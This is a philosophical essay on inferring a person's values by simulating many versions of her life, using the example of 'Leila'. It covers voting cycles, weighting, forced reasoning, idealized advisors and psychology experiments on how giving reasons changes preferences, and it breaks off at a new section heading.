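Suppose the AI simulates 1,000 lives and asks each older Leila whether the real one should have a child. In 600 of these lives she stays in the city where she works, and in the other 400 she moves to the town where her sister lives. Of the Leilas who stay, 240 (40%) recommend having the child. Of those who move, 320 (80%) recommend it. In total, 560 of the 1,000 recommend having the child.

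The real Leila has only a 20% chance of moving, but the Leilas who moved hold 40% of the seats. To correct for this, each Leila who moved now gets half a vote, and each who stayed gets one and a third votes.

| | For the child | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 240 + 320 = 560 | 360 + 80 = 440 |
| Reweighted votes | 320 + 160 = 480 | 480 + 40 = 520 |

The majority has reversed without any simulated Leila changing her mind. The parliament recommends having the child if the lives near her sister have more than 25% of the total weight, and recommends against it if they have less. Simulating a million lives would make the 40% and 80% estimates more precise, but it would not determine how much weight each group should have.

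Weighting lives by their probability may not be neutral. If Leila is unlikely to move only because she can't afford to, her lack of money would count as evidence that she doesn't want a child. If every kind of life gets an equal share instead, the result depends on how the lives are divided into kinds. With staying and moving as the only two kinds, 60% of the weight supports the child. If the city lives are divided into four kinds by neighbourhood, and support for the child is still 40% in each, total support falls to 48%. Leila could set the weights herself, which would fit Yudkowsky's rule that a person's own wishes should govern her extrapolation, but she would have to do it before she knew what any of the lives were like.

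The larger side does not have to win. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A parliament of Leilas could adopt the same rule, but only if someone could compare how strongly its members felt.

### Three lives that produce a cycle

Voting can also fail to produce any winner. Let A be having a child, B emigrating for a job abroad, and C carrying on as she is. Each of three simulated Leilas lives one of these lives and then ranks all three from best to worst:

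- The Leila who emigrated ranks them ABC.
- The Leila who carried on as she was ranks them BCA.
- The Leila who had the child ranks them CAB.

Each ranks her own life second and envies one of the others. The emigrant and the mother prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The emigrant and the Leila who carried on prefer B to C, so B beats C. But the mother and the Leila who carried on prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each individual ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for ordinary elections in the eighteenth century.

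If the parliament first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. A wins if it starts with B and C, and B wins if it starts with C and A, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome. Simulating more lives doesn't help if they divide almost equally among the three rankings. Trading may not help either, because whichever option the three Leilas agree on, two of them would prefer another and could make a new deal. A lottery would be fair to the three of them, but its result wouldn't show what Leila wants.

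### Preferences that differ from world to world

The three Leilas may disagree because their lives have given them different preferences. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, asks which life is better for a person when her preferences depend on the life she leads. In one of his examples, a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In another, an unmarried person would become a perfectionist about marriage after marrying and wish to be single, but if they stayed single, they would have lower standards and wish to be married.

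Bykvist thinks full information brings these possible selves into agreement only when a preference depends on its own survival, as when a bachelor wants to be married only if he would still want it as a husband. Ideals are different, because someone who wants to be honest in the future may want this even if she has stopped caring about honesty by then.

He sets out the difficulty in a grid. Each row gives the attitudes a person would have while leading one life, and each column gives the life she is judging. A positive number means she favours that life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

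| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes if she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she leads, she prefers life 1, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. Life 1 therefore seems better for her. But she would be indifferent to life 1 while leading it and would like life 2 while leading it. This suggests that life 2 is good for her and life 1 is not, so life 1 can't be better. Both arguments look sound, but they contradict each other.

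Bykvist gives up the idea that the life she would prefer in both worlds must be better for her. To compare two lives, he asks how much she would favour each one while leading it, and ignores her opinion of the life she is not leading. In the grid, he compares the numbers on the diagonal, 0 and 6, so life 2 is better.

The diagonal rule also resolves Leila's cycle. Bykvist constructs a cycle with the same structure, and it does not depend on anyone being outvoted. The mother and the emigrant, the only two who have lived either of those lives, agree that having the child is better than emigrating. The two Leilas in each of the other pairs likewise agree about which of their lives is better. Under the diagonal rule, each Leila rates only her own life. If the mother rates hers at 7, the emigrant at 4, and the Leila who carried on at 5, having the child comes out best.

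Bykvist's reasoning also counts against a parliament whose members score every life. In another of his grids, the selves who lead lives 1 and 2 both give life 1 a score of 0 and life 2 a score of 20. A third self, who leads neither, scores them 50 and 5. Life 1 has the higher total, 50 to 45, although both selves who would lead one of these lives prefer life 2. The diagonal rule fits Sobel's premise better than the parliament does, because each evaluator reports only on the life she has lived.

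The rule still requires someone to compare the strength of different selves' attitudes. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Even without these comparisons, the rule can rank a life that a person would like above one that she would dislike.

The rule is designed to determine how well a life would go for the person leading it, which is not quite the purpose of an extrapolation. If the aim is to find out what Leila values now, the rule overrates lives that cause people to like them, as heroin addiction or fifty years of indoctrination might. Bykvist assumes that someone has already excluded preferences that are not rational, autonomous and authentic, but identifying those preferences is much of the task in an extrapolation. The rule also leaves out ideals. If Leila wants to be honest even if she later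 stops wanting to be, the contentment of a dishonest future Leila does not show that she values that future now.

Bykvist considers letting a person's actual preferences decide every comparison. He rejects this partly because a theory of well-being should account for how her character would change. That objection is much weaker when the goal is to infer the values she actually has.

### Past, present and future selves

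Richard Pettigrew defends a compromise between present and later preferences in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post about his book of the same title. He suggests that someone deciding whether to adopt a child, for example, should think of herself as a group of selves with different values. Her present self decides on the group's behalf and will later hand that power to the next self. She owes it to her future selves to give their values some weight because the decision affects them, and she may owe the same to her past selves if their sacrifices put her where she is. She may be entitled to give her present values a bit more weight than theirs, but Pettigrew does not think these duties determine the exact weights.

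The weights can change which choice is better. In an example that ignores past selves, Leila now values having a child at 4 and remaining childless at 7. If she has the child, her future self will value that life at 10, and if she does not, her future self will value the childless life at 6. With equal weights for present and future, having the child scores 7 and remaining childless scores 6.5. If her present self gets 70% of the weight, the scores are 5.8 and 6.7, and she should remain childless. Pettigrew's argument might permit either set of weights.

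His reasons for giving a self weight apply within one actual life, not to a parliament of simulated Leilas, most of whom come from lives that will never happen. Those Leilas will not have to live with her decision, and they made no sacrifices to put her where she is. They offer Leila testimony about what certain lives are like, though if they are conscious, they may also have moral claims of another kind. Voting is a reasonable way to settle a dispute among people who all have a stake in the outcome, but it is a strange way to treat witnesses, who are normally questioned about what they saw and how reliable they are.

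### Growing up alone or together

The Open for Debate post also mentions research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that people who emigrate adopt values closer to those of their new society. If so, the result of a simulated history depends on who else is in it.

This is part of the reason the definition of CEV includes the phrase "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky says that a model of humanity's extrapolated volition should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People predictably live among other people, so a solitary history would be less realistic. He also wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, but allows that it might leave out others, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Any such exclusion needs to be based on what the original people want, because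 otherwise the procedure would rely on someone else's view of good company.

Infants are an extreme case. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating a six-month-old baby purely from its own wishes might produce what he calls a "super-infant" rather than a human adult. The baby's genes and parents direct it toward adulthood, but at that age it has no goal of becoming an adult.

Shared worlds make agreement harder to interpret. If 100 people grow up in 100 separate histories and reach the same opinion, they did not get it from one another. If they grow up together, one persuasive neighbour may have convinced the other 99. Someone could run ten shared worlds, changing the order of events and who meets whom in each, to see whether the same opinion keeps appearing. But that would take 1,000 simulated lives and yield only about ten independent observations of how the group develops. These worlds would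 also require models of Leila's sister and friends, who may never have agreed to take part.

### Living in separate universes

A different proposal, easily confused with extrapolation, also puts people in separate simulated worlds. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into finding out what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on them. He considers combining the values the hardest task and proposes to avoid it by giving each person a simulated universe that an AI continually adapts to her preferences, so nobody would have to compromise. She could live there as a king or a slave, or undo experiences she regrets.

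Yampolskiy assumes that someone has already worked out what each person values. His universes are places to live out those values, whereas the histories in an extrapolation are used to discover them. Leila would move into her personal universe, but in an extrapolation she would stay where she is and receive a verdict on her values.

The two proposals overlap in Yampolskiy's suggestion for measuring how well a universe suits its user, which is to ask for her feedback after she has tried other simulations, potentially all of them. She would then be an evaluator living many lives in sequence, each affecting how she experienced the next.

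Separate universes also can't satisfy every preference. If Leila wants her actual sister to be happy, a happy simulated character who resembles her sister doesn't give her what she wants. Yampolskiy allows two people to share a universe if they accept a common set of values, with the option of a "divorce", but sharing requires them to compromise again. He also acknowledges that some people may want to sabotage other people's universes, and that it is unclear how living in a "fake" world would affect people psychologically. Yudkowsky rejects separate wishes as a starting point because individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules governing how they interact, whereas a collective procedure could later let everyone go their own way.

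### What agreement shows and what to do without it

When many simulated histories lead to the same verdict, the verdict probably does not depend on how they differed, but it may still depend on something they had in common. All 1,000 of Leila's simulated lives start from the same model of her. If that model slightly overestimates how much she likes children, every life has the same error, and running more of them would not reveal it.

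Someone could test for this by putting a different person through the same histories. If a model of a colleague with very different values reaches the same opinion as Leila, the opinion may have come from the histories, or it may be one that nearly everyone would reach. In Arbital's example, nearly all extrapolated people might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but they might still disagree about the best pizza toppings. To distinguish a common value from a common influence, the AI would need to include histories that discourage the opinion. An opinion that Leila keeps when her friends and teachers argue against it is better evidence about her than one she keeps in a thousand histories where everyone encourages it.

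Where histories disagree, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide for themselves. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want, but he allows a limited search for a procedure that gives a coherent answer. The AI could vary how far it extrapolates and try one alternative order for the steps, and a person he calls the Last Judge would check that the result made sense. He keeps the search small because anyone who tries enough procedures can find one that gives the answer they hoped for. Leila's 1,000 lives carry the same risk, since a small change in the weights can reverse the verdict.

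Those lives show that most of Leila's possible selves would recommend having a child if she lived near her sister, and that most would recommend against it if she stayed in the city. This is more useful to her than a single verdict based on a total of 560 votes or 480, because it shows what the decision depends on. She might look into moving before she decides anything else. If her possible selves' votes form a cycle, the AI can tell her that they have no overall ranking of the three lives, and she will have to make the choice herself.

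## Whether forced reasoning changes the person being studied

All 1,000 simulated Leilas gave a verdict on motherhood because the AI required them to. The real Leila was at least already wondering about that question. An AI that had to plan humanity's future would also need her views on matters she has never considered, such as how much the welfare of insects counts, or whether it would be good to create minds that run on computers. It could make a model of her think until it reached an answer. But the thinking might create the answer, and the AI would then credit Leila with a value she never held.

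A proposal from an online discussion of ethics in an infinite universe shows how this could happen. The proposer wanted to judge a universe by how satisfied its inhabitants would be with it. This would involve faithfully simulating each agent's mind, giving the simulation unlimited computing power, and making it ask and answer how desirable that universe is. The proposer accepted that the answer might depend on the wording of the question and on the simulated surroundings.

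A critic gave the example of ants, which seem to prefer some things to others but can't think about universes, and asked how much of the result would reflect the ant and how much the choice of procedure. The proposer replied that an agent has no preferences about things it can't conceive of, so the procedure should cover only things the agent can conceive of. Ants might have no preferences of the relevant kind at all, since an ant that walks to a green leaf when hungry may only be following a rule.

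This reply handles the ant's case, but Leila's is harder because a model of her with unlimited computing power and enough time could learn to conceive of almost anything. If the AI is restricted to questions about what she can conceive of now, it has to drop many of the questions it was meant to settle. If it can also ask about whatever she could learn to conceive of, the restriction excludes almost nothing, and a sufficiently enhanced ant might qualify too.

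### The argument from forced reasoning

The objection to making a model of Leila answer such questions can be set out in steps:

1. Leila has no settled view on a certain question.
2. The procedure makes a model of her reach a view on it.
3. That view is therefore a product of the procedure.
4. A product of the procedure is not evidence of what Leila valued before the procedure began.
5. So the view is not evidence of what Leila valued.

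The problem is the word "product". Suppose someone asks Leila what 17 times 24 is. She has no view, works it out, and says 408. The request caused her to answer, but it didn't determine which answer she gave. The same can happen with values. Leila may never have wondered whether she would mind a stranger on a train reading her diary, but she can say immediately that she would. Her existing feelings about privacy determined that answer, so it is good evidence of what she valued before anyone asked. If "product" only means that the procedure caused her to have a view, premise 4 is false.

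Premise 4 is much more plausible if "product" means that the procedure, rather than anything already in Leila, determined which view she reached. But then premise 3 doesn't follow from the first two. Someone would have to show, for each question, that her existing values didn't determine the answer and that the procedure did. The argument therefore works against only some forced answers.

An AI might reply that it is discovering something about Leila even when her values leave the answer open, because there is always a fact about what she would say under given conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that a person forced to choose in a fully specified situation will choose something. But he thinks it takes a substantial further step to treat that choice as the result of a plan the person already had for working out her values. Leila's choice might depend on the weather or on what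 she had for breakfast, so the AI could learn how she responds to pressure without learning what she values.

### Correcting, drawing out and creating

Suppose Leila buys eggs from a certain farm because she believes its hens live outdoors. When she learns that they never leave a shed, she switches to another farm. The AI has corrected a factual belief, and her aim is the same as before. Ammann (2023) gives a similar example in *Premise one*, an essay defending the claim that human values can change. Someone who likes chocolates wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains some, and loses interest when she finds out it is empty. In a sense she has stopped valuing the box, but she likes chocolates as much as ever.

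The AI next asks Leila's model about shrimp, which the real Leila has eaten for years without considering whether they suffer. Suppose they do, and the model learns this. Leila cares where her eggs come from because she thinks it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a slightly cheaper breakfast. That reason isn't specific to hens. The model thinks it over and gives up shrimp. It needed a new fact, but it also had to work out what an existing value implied about a case Leila had never considered.

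Finally, the AI asks which would be better, a universe containing a trillion contented shrimp and no people, or one containing a million contented people and no shrimp. Leila objects to making animals suffer, but nothing suffers in either universe, so her objection doesn't help her choose. After ten simulated years of studying philosophy, the simulated Leila picks the shrimp. During those years she came to believe that contentment is equally valuable in any creature and that more of it is always better. The real Leila has never believed either claim, and her concern for hens doesn't commit her to them, so the procedure has created a new value.

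It is sometimes hard to tell whether reasoning has drawn out a value or created one. Leila's model could have resolved the conflict between her treatment of hens and of shrimp by concluding that she had been sentimental about hens. Consistency required her to change something, but it didn't determine what. Ammann describes a similar case in which Clara first understands honesty as not saying false things, and later comes to think it also rules out deceiving people without literally lying. Clara might instead have become more interested in whether people are honest from virtue or merely from duty, or in whether white lies are acceptable. Ammann treats a change of values as genuine only if it could, in the relevant sense, have gone another way. On this view, an inevitable change is merely the unfolding of a value the person already held.

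On this test, the model's decision to give up shrimp reveals Leila's values only to the extent that she was already disposed to settle the conflict that way. If she could easily have settled it either way, the decision is partly new, even though she reached it by reasoning from something she believed.

It can also be hard to tell whether learning has corrected a belief or removed a value. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. An agent who is inclined to cooperate studies game theory and starts to betray. The post asks whether this knowledge helped the agent achieve a goal or deleted one. A commenter answered that the agent's goals haven't changed, and that it has either found a better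 way to get what it already wanted or confused itself into thinking that betrayal is the "rational" choice. But the agent may instead have cared about the other player at first and stopped caring after months of thinking about payoffs. It would behave the same way in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires looking at more than its final choice.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

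Before it changes anything, the AI could ask the real Leila whether she would still want the eggs if the hens never went outdoors. If she says no, she has already authorised the correction. The AI could also reverse the correction by telling the model that the report was mistaken and the hens do go outdoors. If the model goes back to the original farm, the fact explains the change. If it doesn't, something else must also have changed the model.

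The AI could check whether the decision about shrimp follows from Leila's objection to cruelty by removing that objection from a model of her and seeing whether the decision disappears. It could also ask the real Leila whether she accepts the principle before telling her where it leads, because someone who has already heard the conclusion may believe that she always held the principle. To find out whether she might have resolved the conflict differently, the AI could vary the order in which it presents the arguments to models of her. If 85 out of 100 models give up shrimp in either order, the decision probably comes from Leila, but if 85 do so in one order and only 20 in the other, the decision depends heavily on the order.

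A different test shows the effect of forcing an answer. Suppose 100 models of Leila have to choose between the two universes, and 90 choose the shrimp. Another 100 study the same material, but the AI lets them leave the question open. Of these, 75 do so, 22 choose the shrimp and 3 choose the people. Leila seems to have a clear preference in the first group, but the second suggests that most versions of her would have no view unless someone demanded one. An AI could accurately report that Leila would probably leave the question open, and that she leans towards the shrimp if she has to choose.

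The evaluator's approval of its own new values is weak evidence. One commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagined designing a utopia for dogs by making them immortal, more intelligent and uninterested in dominating one another. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards, but another commenter warned against treating their not complaining as the same as choosing the change willingly. Carlsmith makes the same point about people, using the example that someone who brainwashed him into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also make him believe the process had opened his eyes.

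Carlsmith also considers asking whether a method of persuasion would have worked with any message. If an orator could convince Leila of anything, we learn nothing about her when he convinces her of one particular thing. But people become attached to their home towns in much the same way wherever they grow up, and few would dismiss that attachment as brainwashing. Other influences work only because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this may see the novel's effect as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would call the change an insight. We can predict both opinions perfectly and still not know which one an extrapolation should use.

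### Why anyone should improve on a person's desires

People already treat some changes of mind as improvements, and this is the most natural reply to the argument from forced reasoning. Loeb begins with this observation, though he concludes that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach to a person's good. The people in his examples, such as the philosopher who learns what lifeguards earn, correct a belief while keeping an aim. The examples therefore give good support for correcting Leila's belief about the hens, but much less for ten years of philosophy that leave her with a new aim.

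The challenge that Enoch illustrates with the watch in *Why idealize?* (2005) also bears on this reply. If a person's responses are what make things valuable, it is unclear why anyone should prefer her improved responses to her actual ones. The rejoinder *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* makes the same point against Sobel, arguing that defenders of these theories rarely count all of a person's actual responses and owe an explanation of why they privilege some.

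For someone trying to infer Leila's values, Enoch's challenge is stronger in some parts of the example than in others. When the AI corrects her belief about the hens, there is an independent fact for it to get right, which is what she already cares about. The same is true, though less clearly, when it works out what her objection to cruelty implies about shrimp. But if her values leave the choice between the two universes open, there is no such fact, and ten more years of thought could not make the answer more accurate.

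One possible answer to Enoch draws an analogy with colour. Norlin describes the standard view that something is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. On this view, yellowness depends on how people respond, yet it still makes sense to take a shirt to the window to check its colour. So there can be a reason to improve conditions even where responses determine the truth. But the analogy depends on broad agreement about what good light is, and there is no similar agreement about the right conditions for thinking about a trillion shrimp. If one tutor's reading list led Leila to prefer the shrimp and another's led her to prefer the people, nobody could say which list had given her better conditions for judging.

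### Whether the informed self has any authority

Even if the procedure produces a definite answer, Rosati questions why the actual person should care about it. According to Norlin, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that an ideal advisor might not care about the same things. The advisor has to understand every option fully, which may require emotional capacities the person lacks. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may have little sense of how much this hurts them. To understand the hurt, her advisor has to empathise with the friends, and may then want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, the advisor's wish may not move her at all. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want it.

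Rosati's objection applies to the simulated Leila who spent ten years studying philosophy. To understand what a shrimp's contentment is worth, she may have had to develop a capacity to care about it that the real Leila lacks. Telling the real Leila the result would not give her that capacity.

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed advisor could exist. Someone choosing between being attentive to others and being deliberately insensitive is choosing which capacities to develop and which to suppress. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would have to be so changeable that it had no stable personality, and therefore no basis for preferring either life. Norlin finds this worrying but not conclusive, because Rosati doesn't prove that such an advisor is impossible. He also thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them.

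Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only when "full information" means knowing everything about one's options. If it means knowing everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting theory, since she writes favourably of judgements that people make when they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A calm, well-informed Leila could tell an AI a lot about hens and shrimp, but she would probably have no answer about the universes. On this version of the theory, the AI would have no reason to make her find one.

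Sobel objects that an advisor used to a far better existence might judge the original person "better off dead". The advisor's new standards could therefore be dangerous to the person it advises, who may have been enjoying her life and may never have asked whether it was worth living. The advisor's standard for a worthwhile life would come from what the procedure had shown it.

A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argued that the advisor should recommend raising the person to its own level rather than killing her, since whoever created the advisor must already know how to bring someone to that level. That would certainly be better, but it would still impose the advisor's standard on someone who might prefer to stay as she is.

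The reply evidently by Yudkowsky attributes the problem to how people judge gains and losses. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose Leila's life is rated 60, death is rated 0, and her advisor is used to 100. The advisor might see her life as a loss of 40 but feel a loss of 80 to 100. If the advisor rated lives by their outcomes, it would see only that 60 is more than 0 and that raising her life to 70 would be a benefit. Yudkowsky would replace judgements that depend on one's starting position with consistent ratings of outcomes. He thinks the AI has to do this anyway, because position-dependent judgements can lead to circular preferences. He would also give the advisor an accurate model of how the original person would feel.

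This removes one cause of the grim verdict, but someone still has to decide how good a life must be to be worth living. An advisor that had come to believe no life below 80 was worth living could rate outcomes consistently and still recommend death. To rule that out, the AI would have to hold fixed Leila's own standard for a life worth living.

### The search for a privileged procedure

Carlsmith has long found it plausible that someone should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. His doubts begin with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into one part of its program. Anyone could make the robot cleverer and check that the instruction was still there, but this wouldn't help them find out what the robot valued, since they could just read the instruction. Humans have no such instruction. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed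 together, and idealization has to turn the mixture into a coherent set of values. On the view Carlsmith is examining, whatever values come out are the person's true values, so nobody can also require idealization to leave the person's true values unchanged.

That last point applies less to an AI trying to find out what Leila already values. She has no complete list of values in her head, but her objection to cruelty is definite enough for an AI to hold fixed while it corrects her beliefs. The problem remains wherever her values are indefinite, because the AI then needs some other reason to prefer one way of thinking to another.

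Carlsmith first looks for a procedure that is right whatever the person wants. Full information seems the best candidate, because someone who knew everything would have nothing left to learn. But a mind that could hold that much would be nothing like his own. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with tiny mirrored machines that perform a computation he can't understand. The machines probably aren't conscious, and the larger version can say only that the result is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, but the larger version tells him that would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether this version of himself has discovered something valuable or gone wrong. Complete knowledge also wouldn't settle how he should weigh two things he wants for their own sake, or whether he should decide calmly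 or in a state of strong empathy.

An AI might instead use the person's own standards to select the changes. This is the purpose of the phrase "more the people we wished we were" in CEV, and it has support in ordinary life, where people often try to acquire values they don't yet have. Ammann summarises the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone who hopes to appreciate fine cooking has a vague idea of what is good about it and works towards a better understanding. If Leila wants to become more consistent in how she treats animals, an AI that draws out the implications for shrimp helps her do something she is already trying to do.

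Carlsmith objects that these standards can conflict as much as any other desires. It is also unclear why a person's wish to be rid of a desire should always override the desire itself. And she may be mistaken about her standards. Someone who endorses a method of reflection, and then finds that it would make her give up something she loves, might reasonably decide that the method was wrong. An AI that treated her approval as final would not let her reject the method.

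The AI could try to infer what standards the person would have after reflection, but it would then need a procedure to decide what counts as reflection. Carlsmith considers adding more checks, such as having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years and take no step until ten more copies had considered it for another thousand. But he sees no reason to stop there when a hundred copies could think for a billion years. For practical purposes, an engineer can stop when the computing power runs out, but that stopping point is harder to accept if the output is meant to be the final truth about what someone values.

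Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are possible advisors, and that the actual person has to decide how much to trust them. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject such a self, even if every method of idealization led to it. He also thinks that working out one's values eventually requires choices that create them, and that predicting those choices can't replace the person making them.

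This makes a forced answer much less authoritative, but extrapolation still has some use. Carlsmith expects that few if any of his plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or devote their lives to eating bricks. He can treat their agreement as good evidence that doing either would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about the mirrored machines.

### Whether the evaluator is still Leila

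Someone might object more simply that after ten years of philosophy, or fifty years of any other experience, the evaluator is no longer Leila. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses the objection that a fully informed self would be a significantly different person. If so, that person's desires might have no more bearing on Leila's good than a stranger's would.

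*Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins 2019) defines a change as radical if it alters several of a person's core values or something deeper in her psychology, such as a basic personality trait. Hawkins thinks that most really radical changes are bad for the people who undergo them, but gives an example of one that seems good. Sharon is a talented painter with recurring major depression. She has come to see the depression as something she must endure to be creative, and is even a little proud of it. A drug would end the depression, but it would also alter her personality, and she would give up painting. She would find other work that fulfilled her just as much, be able to have lasting relationships, and look back on taking the drug as an excellent choice. She doesn't want the drug now and sees nothing good in the life it would bring.

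Hawkins thinks it plausible that taking the drug would still be good for Sharon because of how well her life would then go. On this approach, neither her present desires nor those she would have if fully informed determine what is good for her future self. Hawkins also argues that we can't separate good radical changes from bad ones by appealing to identity in the obvious ways.

Even if Hawkins is right about what is good for Sharon, it doesn't follow that Sharon already values the medicated life. Her later approval would show what she had come to value after the drug changed her. An AI might have a reason to recommend the drug, but it should not tell Sharon that she had wanted it all along.

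Identity therefore doesn't settle how strong an evaluator's verdict is as evidence. Leila at fifteen and Leila at thirty-four are the same person by any ordinary standard, but the older Leila's love of gardening doesn't show that she already loved it at fifteen. And a stranger with similar values might tell her something true about herself. Carlsmith also doubts that an idealized self has to be the same person for its attitudes to count, and suggests that some psychological continuity might be enough. But continuity alone isn't sufficient, since gradual indoctrination preserves much of it. To know what the evaluator's verdict shows about Leila, the AI has to know which of her values survived, which changed, and why.

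### Asking for less

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using "one-step hypotheticals" to find preferences that aren't currently on a person's mind. The AI predicts how the person would answer one short hypothetical question, without putting them through a long course of reflection. For example, it might predict Leila's answer to "If you learned that shrimp feel pain, would you mind eating them?" The intervention ends with her answer. To ask about something else, the AI would start again from the real Leila, not from a model of her that had already discussed shrimp at length.

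This gives the procedure much less time to change her, so each answer comes from a mind close to her original one. But it also loses most of the benefit of a long extrapolation. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer could not say anything useful about the code of an AI after one short question. Leila might also contradict herself, such as by objecting to cruelty in general but being indifferent to the shrimp, and she would have no time to notice. If the AI combines her answers into a single ranking, it has to decide which of the conflicting answers to override. Experiments on real people have also found that even a brief question can create an opinion, especially if its wording suggests one.

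Yudkowsky instead lets the AI extrapolate a long way, but says a young AI should stop rather than guess when its results are too chaotic, so that it doesn't act on them with false confidence. In the same essay he gives a stricter rule for ordinary human helpers, who should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this limit to a superintelligence, partly because he thinks humans are unusually bad at such predictions and too eager to interfere in one another's lives.

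His rule for the AI doesn't prevent every forced answer, because it depends on spread and muddle, and a procedure that gives every model of Leila the same new value produces little of either. The AI would also have to check whether the models would have left the question open if they could.

It could then accept an incomplete answer. In the notation used for extrapolation, V(E(*p*,*h*)) would rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. Leila's ranking might put outdoor eggs above eggs from the shed, and a meal without shrimp above one with shrimp, but leave the two universes unranked. The AI could still use it to rule out many things she would clearly object to. This fits Yudkowsky's own view that there is probably no grand theory of morality for people to discover, and that they will have to decide some questions themselves.

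Leaving a question open is a problem when the decision can't wait. Suppose a government asks the AI whether to build farms that would raise a trillion contented shrimp, and the offer of land expires in a year. If the AI leaves the question open because Leila and everyone else have no view, nobody builds the farms. Not building them may well be the right default, but the AI or its designers will have chosen it rather than found it among Leila's values.

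## Experiments on how questions, reasoning and experience alter attitudes

Nobody can yet compare 100 models of Leila under pressure to answer with 100 under no pressure, but psychologists have made similar comparisons with real people since the 1950s. They ask one group to explain a preference, make a choice, hear an argument or undergo an experience, then compare its later answers with those of another group. If the answers differ, people in the first group may have learned a fact, formed a new preference, or reacted to the situation in a way that would fade within a week. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single measurement taken on the spot, so how to interpret a difference depends largely on whether they measured again later and whom they used for comparison.

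### Giving reasons for a preference

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons again made choices further from expert opinion, measured by the ratings of students who had taken the courses.

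These studies show that giving reasons changes answers, but not that it makes them worse. Someone who prefers a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake if she enjoys it. Wilson and several colleagues raised this objection to the jam study themselves, and designed another experiment in which participants would judge their own choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 female undergraduates five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, while the experimenter was out of the room, picked one to take home.

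In the comparison group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) among those who had given reasons. An average of 25 days later, a different experimenter telephoned and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, scoring 0.26 below the average on a standardised scale, while the comparison group scored 0.26 above it. On the day they chose their posters, the women who had given reasons had liked them just as much as the comparison group had.

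Wilson and colleagues think that the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is good about a funny picture of a cat than about a Monet. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although almost nobody in the comparison group wanted one. They then adopted the attitude that their reasons implied. At home they went back to their usual, less analytical way of looking at pictures and regretted the choice.

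That explanation predicts that the women who took home a cat poster would be the least satisfied. They were, but the researchers reached only six women who had given reasons and chosen a humorous poster, far too few to confirm the explanation. The overall difference in satisfaction is better evidence because it compares everyone in the two groups. Giving reasons also seemed to affect women who had taken few art courses more than those who had taken many. This may be because people who know a subject have more consistent opinions about it and are less likely to think of a reason that conflicts with what they actually prefer.

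If this is right, the verdict a woman gave after reasoning was mostly a temporary response, as her later dissatisfaction showed. An AI could use the same check on an evaluator by letting her stop deliberating, live with her conclusion for a while, and then say whether she is still content with it. The check has limits. A person's habitual reaction to a picture is a reasonable standard for what to hang on her wall, but she may want to lose her habitual reaction to foreigners. Wilson and colleagues similarly note that examining the reasons behind a racial prejudice may be good for people even if it changes their feelings only for a time. They also report that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way.

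### Choosing between two things one likes equally

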